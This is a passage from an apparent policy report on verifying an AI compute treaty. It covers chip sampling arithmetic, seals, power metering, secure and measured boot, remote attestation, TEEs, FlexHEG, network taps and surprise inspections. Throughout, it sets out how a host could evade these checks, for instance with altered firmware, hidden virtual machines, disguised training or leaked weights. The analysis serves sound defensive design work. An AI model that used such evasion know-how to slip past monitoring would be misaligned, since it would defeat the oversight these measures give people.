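Belfield's suggestion that inspectors open randomly chosen racks works because a small sample can reveal a lot about a large site. Let f be the fraction of chips that somebody has altered, for instance to disable their logging. A chip picked at random is unaltered with probability 1 − f, so n chips picked at random are all unaltered with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. That is the chance that the inspectors miss the cheating altogether. To keep it down to 5 percent, they set (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05 and solve for n:

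n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

If 1 percent of the chips are altered, n is 299, and if 0.1 percent are, it is 2,995. Dividing 3 by f gives nearly the same results.

The formula doesn't include the size of the site because it assumes that the site is much larger than the sample. At a site with 100,000 chips, inspectors would open 0.3 percent of them to catch the larger violation and 3 percent to catch the smaller one. When the sample is a large share of the site, the formula somewhat overestimates the number of chips to open. To find at least one of ten altered chips among 100,000, for example, inspectors would have to open about 25,900, but the formula gives 29,956.

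How small a violation inspectors need to catch depends on the cap in the agreement. The table shows how long the altered chips would take to reach two possible caps by themselves, at the speed assumed earlier of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip.

| Altered chips at a site of 100,000 | Chips to open for a 95 percent chance of finding one | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
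|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (10 percent) | 29 | 290 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 (1 percent) | 299 | 8 years | 29 days |
| 100 (0.1 percent) | 2,995 | 79 years | 290 days |
| 10 (0.01 percent) | about 25,900 | 790 years | 8 years |

Under a cap of 10²⁶, someone who wanted to finish a forbidden run within a year would need about 8,000 altered chips, and a sample of 36 chips would have a 95 percent chance of including one. Under the 10²⁴ cap in the MIRI draft, 80 altered chips would be enough, so inspectors would have to sample about 3,700 chips for the same chance, which is about a hundred times more work.

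Inspectors could spread the work over several visits. Opening 100 chips at each of three visits gives the same 95 percent chance of finding a violation in which 1 percent of the chips are altered, if the altered chips stay in place. But the inspectors might not find the violation until the third visit, and 1,000 altered chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in a month.

The sample also has to be random, so the inspectors must choose it themselves and reach the rack before the operator has time to swap anything. Chips in the same server don't count as separate draws, because altered chips have to exchange data to train a model and would probably sit together. Examining all eight chips in each of 38 servers gives 304 chips but counts as only 38 draws if the cheating is concentrated in whole servers. To be safe, the inspectors should open about 299 servers.

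### Recognising an altered chip

The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise every altered chip in their sample. If they recognise only half, they need to sample 598 chips to catch a 1 percent violation. If they recognise one in ten, they need 2,995. If they cannot detect the alteration, they would find nothing even if they opened all 100,000 chips.

Even at an honest site, an examination that wrongly flags one good chip in 1,000 would produce about three false alarms in a sample of 2,995. Inspectors would therefore need a slower, more reliable second test before accusing anyone.

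Some alterations are easy to see, such as an opened casing, an added wire or an older card in place of a new one. Scher and Thiergart say that checking for tampering is easy if the chips already have good tamper-evident features, such as seals or packaging that can't be opened without leaving a mark. They rate such features as highly feasible within one to five years. Some could be added to existing chips, while others would require new ones. Changes to a chip's firmware leave no visible mark, so inspectors have to check what the chip loads when it starts.

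Alterations to the silicon are the hardest to find. Baker and colleagues describe how a laboratory can strip a chip layer by layer, scan each layer with an electron microscope and compare the result with the claimed design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, with features measured in nanometres. The laboratory could save time by using a separate copy of the chip for each layer, or by scanning only the part that handles security.

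This check destroys the chip. At the $30,000 that Baker and colleagues cite for an H100, the chips alone would cost about $9 million for a sample of 299 and $90 million for a sample of 2,995. But a change to the factory's design would normally be in every chip made from it, so f, the share of altered chips, would be close to 100 percent and a handful of chips would be enough. Even if only half the chips had the change, a sample of five would give a better than 95 percent chance of finding it. The larger, more expensive samples would be needed if a factory altered one small batch and mixed it in with the rest.

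A cheat can look for a way round even good sampling. Baker and colleagues point out that the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching one at the weakest part of the system, because a sensible cheat will go there. An operator who expects inspectors to open 299 servers might leave every declared chip alone and put unaltered ones in a room that isn't on the drawings.

### Reconciling power with the declared chips

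Inspectors can also check electricity use for signs of undeclared chips. They multiply the number of declared chips by the power each one should draw, add the power for cooling and other equipment, and compare the total with the meter reading. If the reading is much higher than this total, undeclared equipment is running. Scher and Thiergart put the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts.

The comparison is too coarse to find a small cluster. With an error of 5 percent either way, 6.5 megawatts could go unnoticed, which is enough to run 5,000 H100s. Those could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 19 months. An operator could hide more by running the declared chips below full load and using the saved power for undeclared ones. According to Scher and Thiergart, computing performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year, so the same amount of hidden power would support more computing each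 year.

They add that power accounting is difficult at a site that mixes old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary servers, as many commercial datacentres do. Wasil and colleagues call energy monitoring plausible in theory but "unproven in practice". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often power readings would wrongly suggest AI training, and says regulators need such figures before they rely on the method.

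Separate meters would narrow the error. Baker and colleagues consider putting a power sensor on every chip or, for less precision, on every rack. The example site would need 100,000 chip sensors or 3,125 rack sensors. Even one sealed meter on each hall's supply would help, because inspectors could see which hall was using too much power and search there first.

### Seals, cameras and the loading dock

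Inspectors check the seal on each sampled rack before they open it, and check the other seals and the cameras at the end of the visit. A seal has to break visibly and be hard to replace with a copy, but it doesn't have to be strong. Wasil and colleagues regard the IAEA's seals, each with its own identifier, as the most significant precedent for detailed hardware inspection. When inspectors return, they compare each seal's identifier and condition with their records.

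An intact seal on a rack's front door can save inspectors a recount, but only if the rest of the rack is also closed. Otherwise, a technician could reach the servers from behind without breaking the seal.

Equipment in datacentre racks breaks and needs replacing, a problem that mostly doesn't arise in a nuclear store. If 3 percent of the accelerators at the example site failed each year, technicians would replace about eight a day and break many seals for legitimate reasons. For each broken seal, the inspectors should ask for a repair record, the serial numbers of the old and new chips and camera footage of the work. The operator would also have to keep the faulty chip until the inspectors had seen it. Otherwise, it could explain any missing chip by claiming that the chip had broken and been thrown away.

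Security cameras are already standard in datacentres, but inspectors would probably want to install their own. Scher and Thiergart would point these cameras at the chips to show whether anyone removes, adds or modifies any. Baker and colleagues want the cameras to show signs of any tampering, and they want inspectors to check them on site. If a camera has stopped recording, the team can no longer rely on earlier seals and counts in that aisle, so it should count and sample the aisle again.

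Perimeter monitoring covers what enters and leaves the site. Scher and Thiergart propose that equipment pass through a few gates that both sides watch, citing START, an earlier US-Soviet arms treaty, as a precedent. This would catch a lorry full of accelerators, but a model's weights would leave over the network, so stopping them would require monitoring network traffic too.

### How far to trust these checks

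The three main papers on verification seem to disagree about physical inspection, partly because they rate different things.

Scher and Thiergart give counting chips their highest feasibility grade, which means they know of no major technological obstacle, and they think it could be in place within a year. They give perimeter monitoring the same grade, with a limit of two years. Fences and cameras already exist, and the two sides would only have to share them. The grades assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call this assumption very optimistic and have low confidence in most of their estimates.

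Baker and colleagues ask whether a method would hold up against a state determined to cheat. They class cameras, design verification and inspections for undeclared clusters as only supplementary, because these methods either cover too little of the problem or can clearly be evaded even when inspectors use them well. A search for hidden clusters, for example, could miss a datacentre underground or underwater, or a training run spread over many small sites. Baker and colleagues still see some value in these methods, because hiding a site takes more people and contractors, any of whom might talk.

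They have more faith in tracking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, which they include among their main methods. A datacentre visit would be one stage of that tracking. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips, so the two papers agree more than their ratings suggest. An inspectorate could start counting chips early, but it would need the factories' records to know how many there should be.

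Wasil and colleagues take a middle position. They think that inspections with enough access would make verification much more robust and that the expertise already exists, although governments still have to decide what standards inspectors should apply. They also list ways to cheat, such as concealing hardware and doctoring logs, and warn that inspections need the host's agreement, which may give the host time to hide things. They test neither the inspection methods nor the evasions. None of the three papers reports a trial in which inspectors searched a real datacentre for hidden or altered chips, so they don't show how often such searches would succeed.

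### What the hardware was computing

Physical checks can show that the hardware is present and intact, but inspectors learn little from them about what it computed between visits. At the example site, inspectors could find that the building matches its drawings, the chips match the register and the seals are intact. At the speed assumed above, those 100,000 chips can still perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, enough for a dozen training runs at the 10²⁶ cap.

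The count sets an upper limit, which can be enough to rule out a forbidden run at a small site. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors at a large site would probably need chips that log their own activity to detect unauthorised training.

Measurements of power and network traffic can also help. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software given detailed readings from inside a cluster has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. But the operators in those tests weren't trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the method on operators who are. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a state could tolerate a 20 percent slowdown in training to make it look like inference.

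To make this harder, they propose that an inspector review the code while a cluster runs a permitted job, and record the cluster's power use at the same time. Later readings would have to stay close to that pattern. The operator would have to reveal its code once, but not at every visit.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about slowing the links between chips, which the MIRI draft also allows. Operators would divide their accelerators into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links within each group and slow links outside it. Inspectors could examine the networking equipment without seeing any code, and cameras could show whether anyone had changed it. The slow links would hamper some permitted services, since they might not handle images or video, and developers might eventually find ways to train across them.

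## Boot-level access to hardware

Physical checks also do not reveal what software controls the chips. An operator could, for example, change a chip's firmware so that the chip omits certain jobs from its activity log. Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip or server and controls it before the operating system loads. To detect such a change, inspectors need a way to examine what a machine loads from the moment it starts.

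"Boot-level access" has no agreed legal meaning. A state that granted it in a treaty could be granting any of four powers, which range from reading a version number to deciding whether a machine may start.

| Power | What it gives inspectors | What it costs the host |
|---|---|---|
| Read the firmware version | A list of the versions that the servers report | Almost nothing |
| Receive signed proof of what loaded | Evidence that a chip started with particular software | Some information about which software it uses |
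| Start a machine from the inspectors' own software | A view of the hardware that doesn't depend on the operator's system | Lost working time, and foreign code on the server |
| Hold keys that decide what may load | The ability to block software in advance | Control over whether its own machines run |

Version numbers are easy to collect because operators already track them for maintenance. At the example site with 12,500 servers, a list would show which machines had missed a security update. However, altered firmware can report a false version number. Signed proof is harder to fake because the operator can't easily extract the signing key from the chip.

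To use the third power, inspectors would plug in a drive with a small operating system of their own, restart the server from it, copy out the firmware for comparison and count the accelerators. They would no longer depend on what the operator's software displays. The operator would first have to move its customers' work elsewhere, and would probably want to disconnect any disks that hold model weights. Altered firmware could still deceive the inspectors, because the server's existing firmware loads their software and could give it false answers.

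Only the fourth power lets inspectors prevent something, and it is popular among people who draft agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, of which four include checks on the chip itself, three include firmware that stops working unless its licence is renewed, and four include kill switches.

### How a server starts

A server starts in stages, each of which loads the next. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes the usual order. (The post comes from a MIRI fellowship and doesn't necessarily reflect the institute's views.)

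1. Permanent code inside the processor runs as soon as the power comes on. The factory builds it into the silicon. Together with a key in the chip, it forms the root of trust, the part on which every later check depends.
2. This code loads the firmware, which sets up the memory and finds attached devices such as accelerators.
3. The firmware loads the bootloader, a small program that finds the operating system.
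4. The bootloader loads the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls every other program's access to the hardware.
5. On rented machines, a hypervisor then divides the server into virtual machines, one or more for each customer. Normally it can read their memory.
6. Last comes the workload, for example a training run or a chatbot.

No boot stage can reliably check the stages before it, because they control the information it receives. Anyone who alters the firmware can therefore feed false information to the operating system and all the programs that run on it.

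Each accelerator also has its own start-up process. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an Nvidia H100 has keys fused into the chip at the factory, checks the signature on its firmware, and can send a signed report to the server's CPU. The example site, with 100,000 accelerators, would therefore have at least 112,500 start-ups to check, one per server and one per accelerator.

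Most datacentre servers also contain a second, much smaller computer called the baseboard management controller. It has its own processor, firmware and network connection, and it works even when the main processor is off. Technicians use it to restart a server, install an operating system or update firmware remotely. Anyone who controls it can, at a level below the operating system, change what the server loads, so an agreement that covered only the CPU and the accelerators would leave a large gap. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that a replacement controller could do the monitoring.

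### Secure boot and measured boot

Secure boot checks the signature on each piece of software before running it and blocks anything without a valid one. In the form of secure boot that Petrie and Aarne describe for firmware, the signature has to be the manufacturer's. Some devices add rollback protection, which rejects versions numbered below a stored minimum. Without it, an operator could install an old version that has a valid signature but a known security hole.

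Measured boot doesn't refuse anything. Before each stage runs, the machine computes a hash of it (the measurement) and adds this to a special register by a fixed rule:

new value = hash(old value ‖ measurement)

The sign ‖ means the two values are written one after the other. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value, and the register resets only when the machine restarts.

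To illustrate the rule with a toy hash, suppose every value has two digits and the hash of a four-digit number is its remainder after division by 97.

| Stage | Measurement | Old value ‖ measurement | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power on | – | – | 00 |
| Firmware | 41 | 0041 | 41 |
| Bootloader | 17 | 4117 | 43 |
| Operating system | 58 | 4358 | 90 |

An inspector who knows the three approved measurements can calculate that the final number should be 90. If somebody alters the bootloader so that its measurement is 18, the register goes to 44 and then to 93. If the approved operating system loads before the approved bootloader, the result is 75. The final number therefore depends on every component and on the order in which they load.

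This example has so few possible results that a cheat could hide the altered bootloader by loading an operating system with a measurement of 55, which would bring the register back to 90. A real hash function such as SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find a match.

Inspectors would want both methods because they cover different failures. Secure boot stops an unsigned program but accepts anything the keyholder has signed, including a special version for one dishonest customer. Measured boot lets that version run, but the register will show a different value.

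### From challenge to signed answer

In remote attestation, a device sends its measurements to a remote party in a signed report. The internet standard for it distinguishes three roles, which *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) lists as the attester, the verifier and the relying party. In a datacentre inspection, these could be the server, the inspectorate's technical staff, and the inspectors who use the result.

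To check a server, the technical staff send it a random number that they have never used before. The server's security hardware combines this number with the register value and the firmware versions, and signs the result with its attestation key. The server sends back the signed result with a chain of certificates in which the manufacturer vouches for that key.

The staff first trace the certificates to the manufacturer's root key and check the signature. Next they check that the report contains their random number, since without it the operator could resend a valid report from last month. They then compare the register value with the one for approved software and check the firmware versions for known vulnerabilities. If the server has accelerators, its start-up program can collect their reports and attach them. The exchange can run automatically, so the inspectorate could check all 12,500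 servers every day.

A valid report doesn't show where the server is. To match it to a machine in the hall, inspectors have to record each chip's key when they count the chips, and recheck a sample on later visits.

### What an honest report leaves open

If every server returns a good report, the inspectorate knows that chips with recognised keys recorded the approved software when the servers last started. But a server can run for months without restarting, and someone could exploit any flaw in its operating system to change programs after the measurement.

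The measurement may also leave out something important, such as a setting that turns off logging. Someone who finds such an omission can cheat without breaking any cryptography. Gloria Z thinks these omissions are perhaps the most likely way for the scheme to fail, and notes that the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasised them in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI service.

A matching hash shows that the software is the approved version, but not that the approved version obeys the rules. To establish that, reviewers would have to read the source code and confirm that the running program came from it. The best way to confirm this is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical program. Gloria Z says that this isn't yet normal practice, and AI companies' secrecy about their code would make it harder.

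The largest gap is undeclared work. Commercial attestation usually covers one virtual machine, and the hypervisor could start a second, unmonitored one beside it. In Gloria Z's rough example, a site has 10,000 accelerators that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. Hidden work using 1 percent of that capacity would reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days. Inspectors could narrow the gap by also demanding a report on the hypervisor and approving only a hypervisor that blocks undeclared virtual machines.

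Even a complete report contains little information about what the approved software produced. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, therefore proposes joining a signed log of what an AI agent did and who authorised it with a hardware report on the machine that ran it. With both records, a verifier could investigate whether the model the operator claims to have used produced a given output. Sokolov has shown that the records can be joined, but only on emulated hardware, so the demonstration provides no hardware guarantee.

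### The manufacturer's root key

All these checks depend on a root key that belongs to the chip's manufacturer. Intel, AMD and Nvidia, all American companies, make the processors that Gloria Z discusses. Anyone who can use such a root key can certify an attestation key that belongs to no real chip, then use it to sign a report with any measurements they like.

The effect on a US-Chinese agreement would depend on who was inspecting whom. Chinese inspectors at an American site would have to assume that Washington could order an American chipmaker to certify false reports. American inspectors at a Chinese site full of Nvidia chips would have less reason to doubt the reports, but their hosts might suspect that Nvidia had built in a way to spy on them. With Chinese-made chips, these concerns would be reversed. Attestation is therefore most convincing to the country that made the chips, but under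 an agreement it has to convince the other country.

Spreading the power to certify among several parties would help, as Gloria Z suggests. For instance, inspectors from both countries could be at the factory when it installs the keys, and each country could add a key of its own. They would still have to trust that the chip matches its design. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites a 2026 survey of ways to check a chip's design and manufacture, which found that no single method is sufficient against a highly capable adversary. A software update also can't repair a hidden flaw in the silicon.

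Researchers have proposed three main ways to deal with this: improving the protected areas in today's chips, adding new hardware that both sides have examined, and designing the inspection so that neither side has to trust the other's chips.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area where a program runs beyond the reach of the operating system, the hypervisor and, ideally, the machine's owner. The chip encrypts the program's memory with a key that no software can read, and attestation shows which program is inside. Newer versions protect a whole virtual machine, so developers can use ordinary software.

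This could let an inspector's program handle the operator's secrets without revealing them. For example, the program might compare a model's weights with a list of approved models and send out only "yes" or "no". The operator could read the program's code to confirm that nothing else could leave, and the inspectorate would know from the attestation that the operator hadn't changed the program.

TEEs have a practical advantage over the alternatives because companies already sell them. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and the smaller firm Tinfoil have published designs for AI services that use TEEs to keep conversations private even from the provider. Gloria Z argues that an inspectorate could build on this work, since the companies have a commercial reason to fix many of the same problems.

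However, the commercial products are designed to protect against a dishonest administrator or another customer on the same machine. A suspected cheat under a treaty is a stronger opponent, because it owns the building and can take the chips to a laboratory. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from TEEs, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls the history of Intel's early version cautionary. Gloria Z regards most of these flaws as fixable and considers the manufacturer's root key the biggest open question.

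The scale of frontier training may be another obstacle. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that protected computing on accelerators doesn't yet extend across several chips, which would rule out using it for a frontier training run. But the claim comes from an older report, which already forecast that Nvidia would add the feature in its next generation, so the limit may be out of date.

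### FlexHEG

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would replace the manufacturer's secret design with an open-source system that anybody can examine. The name goes back at least to an August 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a guarantee processor that monitors how the accelerator is used and a secure enclosure that protects the processor and accelerator from tampering.

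In the strongest version, the guarantee processor sits on the path that data takes into and out of the accelerator, so it can check the work without relying on the accelerator's own reporting. For instance, it could count operations across many chips and sign a statement that a run stayed below the cap. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect the technology's most distinctive advantages to be in international governance, because chip owners could make verifiable claims about past and future use.

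These two kinds of claim need different enclosures. For claims about the past, Petrie and Aarne think the enclosure only needs to show evidence of tampering, so that nobody can interfere with large numbers of devices unnoticed. Claims about the future need more, because an owner who no longer cares about getting caught could remove the monitor. The enclosure would have to permanently disable the accelerator when someone tries to break in.

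Building the monitor into the accelerator offers the best protection and takes the longest. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to add it to the leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop mattering for frontier development. If a manufacturer started in October 2026, the changeover would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034. Adding a separate device to existing servers, perhaps by replacing the card that connects each accelerator to the network, would be quicker, but an attacker could detach it more easily. A firmware update would be quicker still and would rely on the security the chip already has.

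Open designs help with the manufacturer's root key only if the factory follows them. Both sides can read the designs, but they also have to take finished devices apart to check that the chips match. This is much easier for a small, simple processor than for an entire accelerator, but the problem remains. A flaw in a single guarantee processor design would also affect every device that used it.

### Network taps and re-computation

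In the 2026 MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya assumes that rival states won't trust the same complex chip. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could accept, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. The proposed system therefore lets each side use its own computers and compares the results. Both sides need to trust only simple optical and physical components that they can inspect.

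Suppose a datacentre sends a chatbot's answer to a user. A network tap on the outgoing cable sends the verifier (the inspectorate or the rival state) only hashes of the traffic, as in the fingerprinting design described earlier. An optical splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, gives the operator an identical copy of everything the tap sends. The operator computes the same hashes from its own record of the traffic and compares them with this copy to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else.

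The hashes commit the operator to its record, because any later change would cause a mismatch. The operator also keeps a list of the work it says produced each piece of traffic.

Weeks later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator must supply the matching data to a sealed auditing room on its own site. The room contains at least three small clusters: one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes and reruns the declared computation. All the clusters must agree before any result leaves the room, and the result can be as short as a list of the hashes that passed.

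If the data are missing or don't match, the operator fails the check. If they match but the second run produces a different result, the cause could be cheating or a technical fault, so the two sides investigate. They also investigate if the clusters' results differ.

The second run has to match the first exactly, which is difficult because AI chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Cankaya proposes that the operator record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together, which is the only item that changes from moment to moment.

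### What the taps would catch

A state that had secretly trained a model at the site might want to get the weights out. In one of Cankaya's examples, a site with 200,000 accelerators answers 17 billion requests a day. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, each word fragment in a streamed answer carries about 200 bytes of packaging. Assuming a typical answer has 1,000 fragments and the stolen model is one terabyte, each answer takes up 200 kilobytes and the model would fill five million fake answers, or 0.03 percent of a day's traffic. By the same arithmetic as for altered chips, re-running 10,000 random answers would have a 95 percent chance of including a fake one. Sending the model out over 100 days wouldn't lower the overall chance of detection if the verifier kept checking 10,000 answers a day.

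The operator might try to bypass the cable by sending data through radio signals or the power lines. Cankaya doesn't expect anyone to block these completely, but thinks shielding and jamming could keep the rate below a kilobit per second. At that speed, sending one terabyte would take about 250 years.

Small secrets are much harder to catch. A state could keep a forbidden model on the site and send out one page of text, such as a design or a plan, inside a single answer. The verifier would have about a one in 1.7 million chance of picking that answer to check. Cankaya argues that a state that wants to keep its cheating secret must avoid being caught even once. This argument holds for a state that sends thousands of forbidden answers, but not for one that needs very few.

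The taps also don't prevent the hidden training itself. To detect it, Cankaya suggests comparing the declared work with what the hardware could have done, and testing what is in its memory. In a memory test, the verifier requests a random piece of the data that a server is supposed to hold, and times the reply. The verifier can also fill the memory with random data to leave no room for anything else. This would take tens of minutes for a group of servers, or hours if their disks were included. Nobody has yet shown that such a test can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's over the network.

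People would still have to guard the site and inspect the wiring, since a single untapped cable would defeat the system. The paper doesn't cover undeclared datacentres. I still expect rival states to find this approach easier to accept than the other two, because they would not have to argue about the manufacturer's root key. It also works with chips already in use, and Cankaya wants it to take weeks or months to install and to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors.

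### Readiness in 2026

The April 2026 taxonomy in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working prototypes or products. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts.

| Mechanism | Rating | Main obstacle |
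|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation with commercial TEEs | Near-term | Designed for cloud customers |
| Remote attestation that a hostile state can't defeat | Requires R&D | The owner has physical access to the chip |
| TEE reports on AI workloads | Requires R&D | Security flaws and large clusters |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D | Strong physical protection could take several years |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D | Existing counters are for debugging and easy to interfere with |
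| Off-switches inside the chip | Requires R&D | New chips have to replace old ones |
| Disabling chips remotely | Requires R&D; politically speculative | States' objections to foreign control |
| Joint cryptographic approval of training runs | Speculative | No prototype |

A single author assigned these ratings from published work, without testing any hardware, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. The taxonomy doesn't rate network taps. Stock exchanges and telephone companies already use ordinary taps, but the version for a treaty needs extra parts. One is an "active warden", a device that rewrites the unused fields of network messages and changes their timing so that nobody can hide information in either. Cankaya says nobody has yet built one with its rules fixed in hardware.

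The tests from 2026 are small. Cankaya has exactly reproduced the calculations of a 4-billion-parameter model, tiny by frontier standards, on different hardware. Amodo Design, an engineering company, has begun experiments with wiping memory and is studying optical taps at datacentre speeds. The device in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* is still a design, although its inventors think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. Nobody seems to have published a test of a complete FlexHEG device, which its designers hoped to have ready for large-scale use by 2027. Even guidance on the commercial technology is unfinished. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (2026), a report on confidential computing from the US standards agency NIST, was a first public draft in May.

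An inspectorate set up today could collect firmware versions and commercial attestation reports. Checking these would catch careless operators and make cheating harder for companies, but they shouldn't count as strong evidence of compliance when a government controls the site or the manufacturer.

### Spying and switching off

Governments have good reason to worry about a foreign device or key this deep in their computers, because a mechanism that is hard for them to remove is also hard for them to control. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop of hardware and policy researchers, lists both tamper resistance and the owner's privacy among the open problems.

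The four powers carry different risks of spying. Version numbers and signed reports reveal little beyond which software the site uses, but a list of outdated firmware would help a hacker, so the inspectorate would have to protect it. Starting a server with foreign software is riskier, so the host should be able to read the software's code and keep the server off the network while the software runs.

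Cankaya's auditing room carries a larger risk because the verifier's own machines handle weights and customers' data there. Even a few leaked bits could matter. A rigged machine could leak one bit through a deliberate failure, since the other side would notice the missing result. The two sides would therefore need to agree in advance how many faults to tolerate.

A host might also fear that the inspectorate could shut down its site. A passive splitter can't do this, but an active warden sits in the path of the traffic and could cut the site off if it failed. A firmware licence can throttle the chips themselves. In one scheme that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes, a chip falls to 1 percent of its performance when its licence expires. A dispute, or even a broken connection to the licensing office, could stop a hospital's AI system along with a forbidden training run. The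 paper notes that the IAEA has no comparable power to disable a nuclear plant remotely.

Many countries already accept part of this risk by using American accelerators with secure boot, because an American company decides which firmware those chips will load. But they chose to buy those chips and can try to buy from another supplier. A treaty would make them permanently dependent on a body in which their rivals have a vote.

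The usual proposal is to share the keys. If seven governments held one key each and a licence needed four signatures, it would take four governments to stop a site by refusing to sign. If the licence needed all seven, any one of them could stop it. With only two countries, neither possible threshold works well. If a licence needs both signatures, each country can switch off the other's datacentres, and if it needs only one, the host can sign licences for its own. The MIRI draft would start with only the United States and China on its Executive Council, so its remote off-switch would face this problem.

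It is also unclear how much an off-switch in the chip would add where inspectors are present. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point, which would be enough to carry out the MIRI draft's shutdown rule. The switch would matter mainly for stolen chips and for a host that had expelled the inspectors. A government would also most fear having its computers disabled in those cases, so negotiators would do better to ask for signed reports and network taps first and leave the keys with the host.

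## Surprise visits and challenge inspections

Signed reports and network taps provide information between visits, but inspectors still have to check the hardware in person, and an operator who knows the date can prepare. Arms control agreements provide for several kinds of visit, which differ widely in how much warning the host gets.

### Four kinds of visit

A 2017 IAEA guide for designers of nuclear fuel plants defines two kinds of surprise inspection. In a short notice random inspection, the agency picks the date at random and gives the state brief notice, such as 24 hours. In an unannounced inspection, it gives no notice before the inspectors arrive. Both normally cover places the state has already declared.

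Special inspections and complementary access, described earlier, let nuclear inspectors visit places outside their routine inspections. A challenge inspection begins when one state accuses another, and the inspectors can go anywhere in the accused country.

| Visit | Notice | Trigger | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short notice random | About 24 hours | A randomly chosen date | Declared sites |
| Unannounced | None | The inspectorate's own choice | Declared sites |
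| Special (nuclear) | Whatever the agency and the state agree | Information that doesn't add up | Beyond the agreed points, including undeclared places |
| Challenge (chemical) | At least 12 hours before inspectors reach the country | Another state's accusation | Any place the accused state controls |

Unannounced visits are hard to arrange. If the inspectors have to apply for visas or ask for an escort from the capital, the government knows they are coming and could warn the operator.

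### The chance of a visit during a breach

The usual argument for surprise inspections is that operators who can't predict a visit will follow the rules all the time. Whether they do depends largely on how often inspectors come and how long a breach lasts.

Suppose inspectors visit r times a year on average, at random moments, and a breach lasts d years. Divide the breach into n short intervals. The chance of a visit in any one interval is about rd/n, so the chance that all n pass without a visit is (1 − rd/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−rd). Therefore:

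chance of at least one visit during the breach = 1 − exp(−rd)

| Length of the breach | 4 visits a year | 12 visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 98% | over 99.9% |
| Three months | 63% | 95% |
| One month | 28% | 63% |
| One week | 7% | 21% |
| Seven hours | 0.3% | 1% |

The last row matters because 100,000 accelerators, at the speed assumed earlier, would reach the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ operations in only seven hours. Inspectors would have to visit about 3,750 times a year, or ten times a day, to have a 95 percent chance of being on site during such a run, so stationing them there permanently would be simpler. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take the same site 29 days, and monthly visits would have a 61 percent chance of coinciding with it.

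These figures give the chance that inspectors visit during a breach, whether or not they detect it. If each visit has only a 50 percent chance of uncovering the breach, r must be halved, and monthly visits would catch a three-month breach 78 percent of the time instead of 95 percent.

Random timing can also leave long gaps between inspections. If inspectors came on the first day of every quarter, a violator could start the next day and have almost three months without risk. Random dates remove that safe period, but with four visits a year on average, there is a 14 percent chance that a given six months will pass with none. At fuel plants, the IAEA usually checks the whole inventory once a year and makes other visits in between, some of them at random, to verify what has come in and gone out. Datacentre inspectors could likewise count the chips once a year and make some random visits in between.

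Whether the chance of detection deters a violator depends on how much it could gain or lose. A rational violator will hold back if pL is greater than (1 − p)G, where p is the chance of detection, L is its loss if caught, and G is its gain if undetected. At p = 63 percent, a loss of about 0.6 times the gain is enough. At 1 percent, the loss would have to be about a hundred times the gain. A government that expects a lasting military advantage from a forbidden model may not believe that any penalty is that large.

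### What inspectors find when they arrive

Surprise inspections work best against things that are hard to move. At the example site, 50 technicians each removing two servers an hour would need more than five days to remove all 12,500. Even with a day's warning, inspectors would still find most of them there. The same applies to unregistered chips in a back room or fast cables where the agreement allows only slow ones.

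A technician can stop a computation with one command. Within minutes, the operator could delete the training code and have the chips running a chatbot instead. Over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection, the operator could send a one-terabyte model to another country in 80 seconds. Even if inspectors arrived without warning, all of this could happen before they got through the gate.

A surprise inspection of a datacentre therefore helps only if the work has already been recorded in a form the operator can't alter. Inspectors can then compare that record with what the machines are doing.

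### The mailbox at fuel plants

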